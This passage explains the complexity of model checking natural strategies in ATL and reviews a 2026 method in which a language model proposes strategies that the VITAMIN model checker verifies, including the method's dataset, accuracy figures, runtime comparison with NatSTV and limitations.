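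For memoryless natural strategies and a fixed k, model checking takes polynomial time. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. The usual method tries one strategy after another, and the number of candidates is at most on the order of

s^(k²) · a^k,

where s is the number of propositions and connectives and a is the number of actions. For s = 6 and a = 3, this is about 270 million for k = 3 and over 200 trillion for k = 4. Checking a single candidate is easy by comparison, because its rules remove most of the transitions and leave an ordinary temporal formula to check.

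### Letting a language model propose the strategy

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) makes use of this difference. A large language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a strategy, and the model checker VITAMIN decides whether it works:

1. The language model receives the concurrent game structure, the coalition, the formula and the bound k, and writes a list of rules for each member.
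2. A program rejects answers that have the wrong format or mention unknown agents, propositions or actions.
3. VITAMIN checks the size of the strategy and whether it guarantees the goal.
4. If the strategy fails, the language model may get an explanation and another attempt.

The method accepts a strategy only if VITAMIN has verified it. A mistake by the language model can therefore waste time or miss an ability, but it cannot make the method report an ability that the coalition lacks. A fast check in standard ATL can also give a negative answer, because a coalition with no strategy of any size has no short one.

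For the experiments, the researchers built a dataset of 4,211 models with formulas. Five experts wrote the first examples, and programs produced variants of them, for example by renaming actions, redirecting transitions or changing k. When splitting the data for development and testing, the researchers kept variants of the same example together so that the prompt wasn't tuned on near-copies of the test cases.

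In the test on 1,411 cases, the method reached 92% accuracy. In 41 cases the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, and in 72 it produced no valid strategy although the ATL check indicated that one might exist. The 92% excludes 51 cases in which the answer was cut off at the 8,192-token limit. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%.

Some of the 72 may not be mistakes. The ATL check ignores the bound k, so it can be positive even when every winning strategy is longer than k allows. Separating these cases from real mistakes would require the exhaustive search that the method is meant to avoid. The method can therefore confirm an ability, but if it finds no strategy and ATL does not rule one out, the result is inconclusive.

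The paper also compares running times with NatSTV, a tool that searches exhaustively:

| Tool | States | Coalition size | Bound k | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| NatSTV | 8 | 2 | 8 | 12.4 |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 95.7 |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
| With language model | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| With language model | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
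| With language model | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| With language model | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 |

The new method's times grow much more slowly, but no two rows are for the same task. A large bound k gives an exhaustive search many more candidates to try, but it makes the language model's task easier because every strategy that fits a small bound also fits a larger one. On the smallest models, NatSTV is far faster even with a higher bound.

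Fifty states is also far fewer than the millions that a BDD-based tool can handle. The language model has to read the whole system model as text, so its context window and the graphics card's memory limit how large the system model can be. Reading compact rules instead of a list of transitions might help, and the researchers list shorter encodings as a next step. They tested the full method with only one fairly small open-weight language model, so the 92% is weak evidence of what the strongest language models of late 2026 could do. The experiment also does not measure how well a language model can turn a plain-English requirement into a formula, because the dataset included the formulas.
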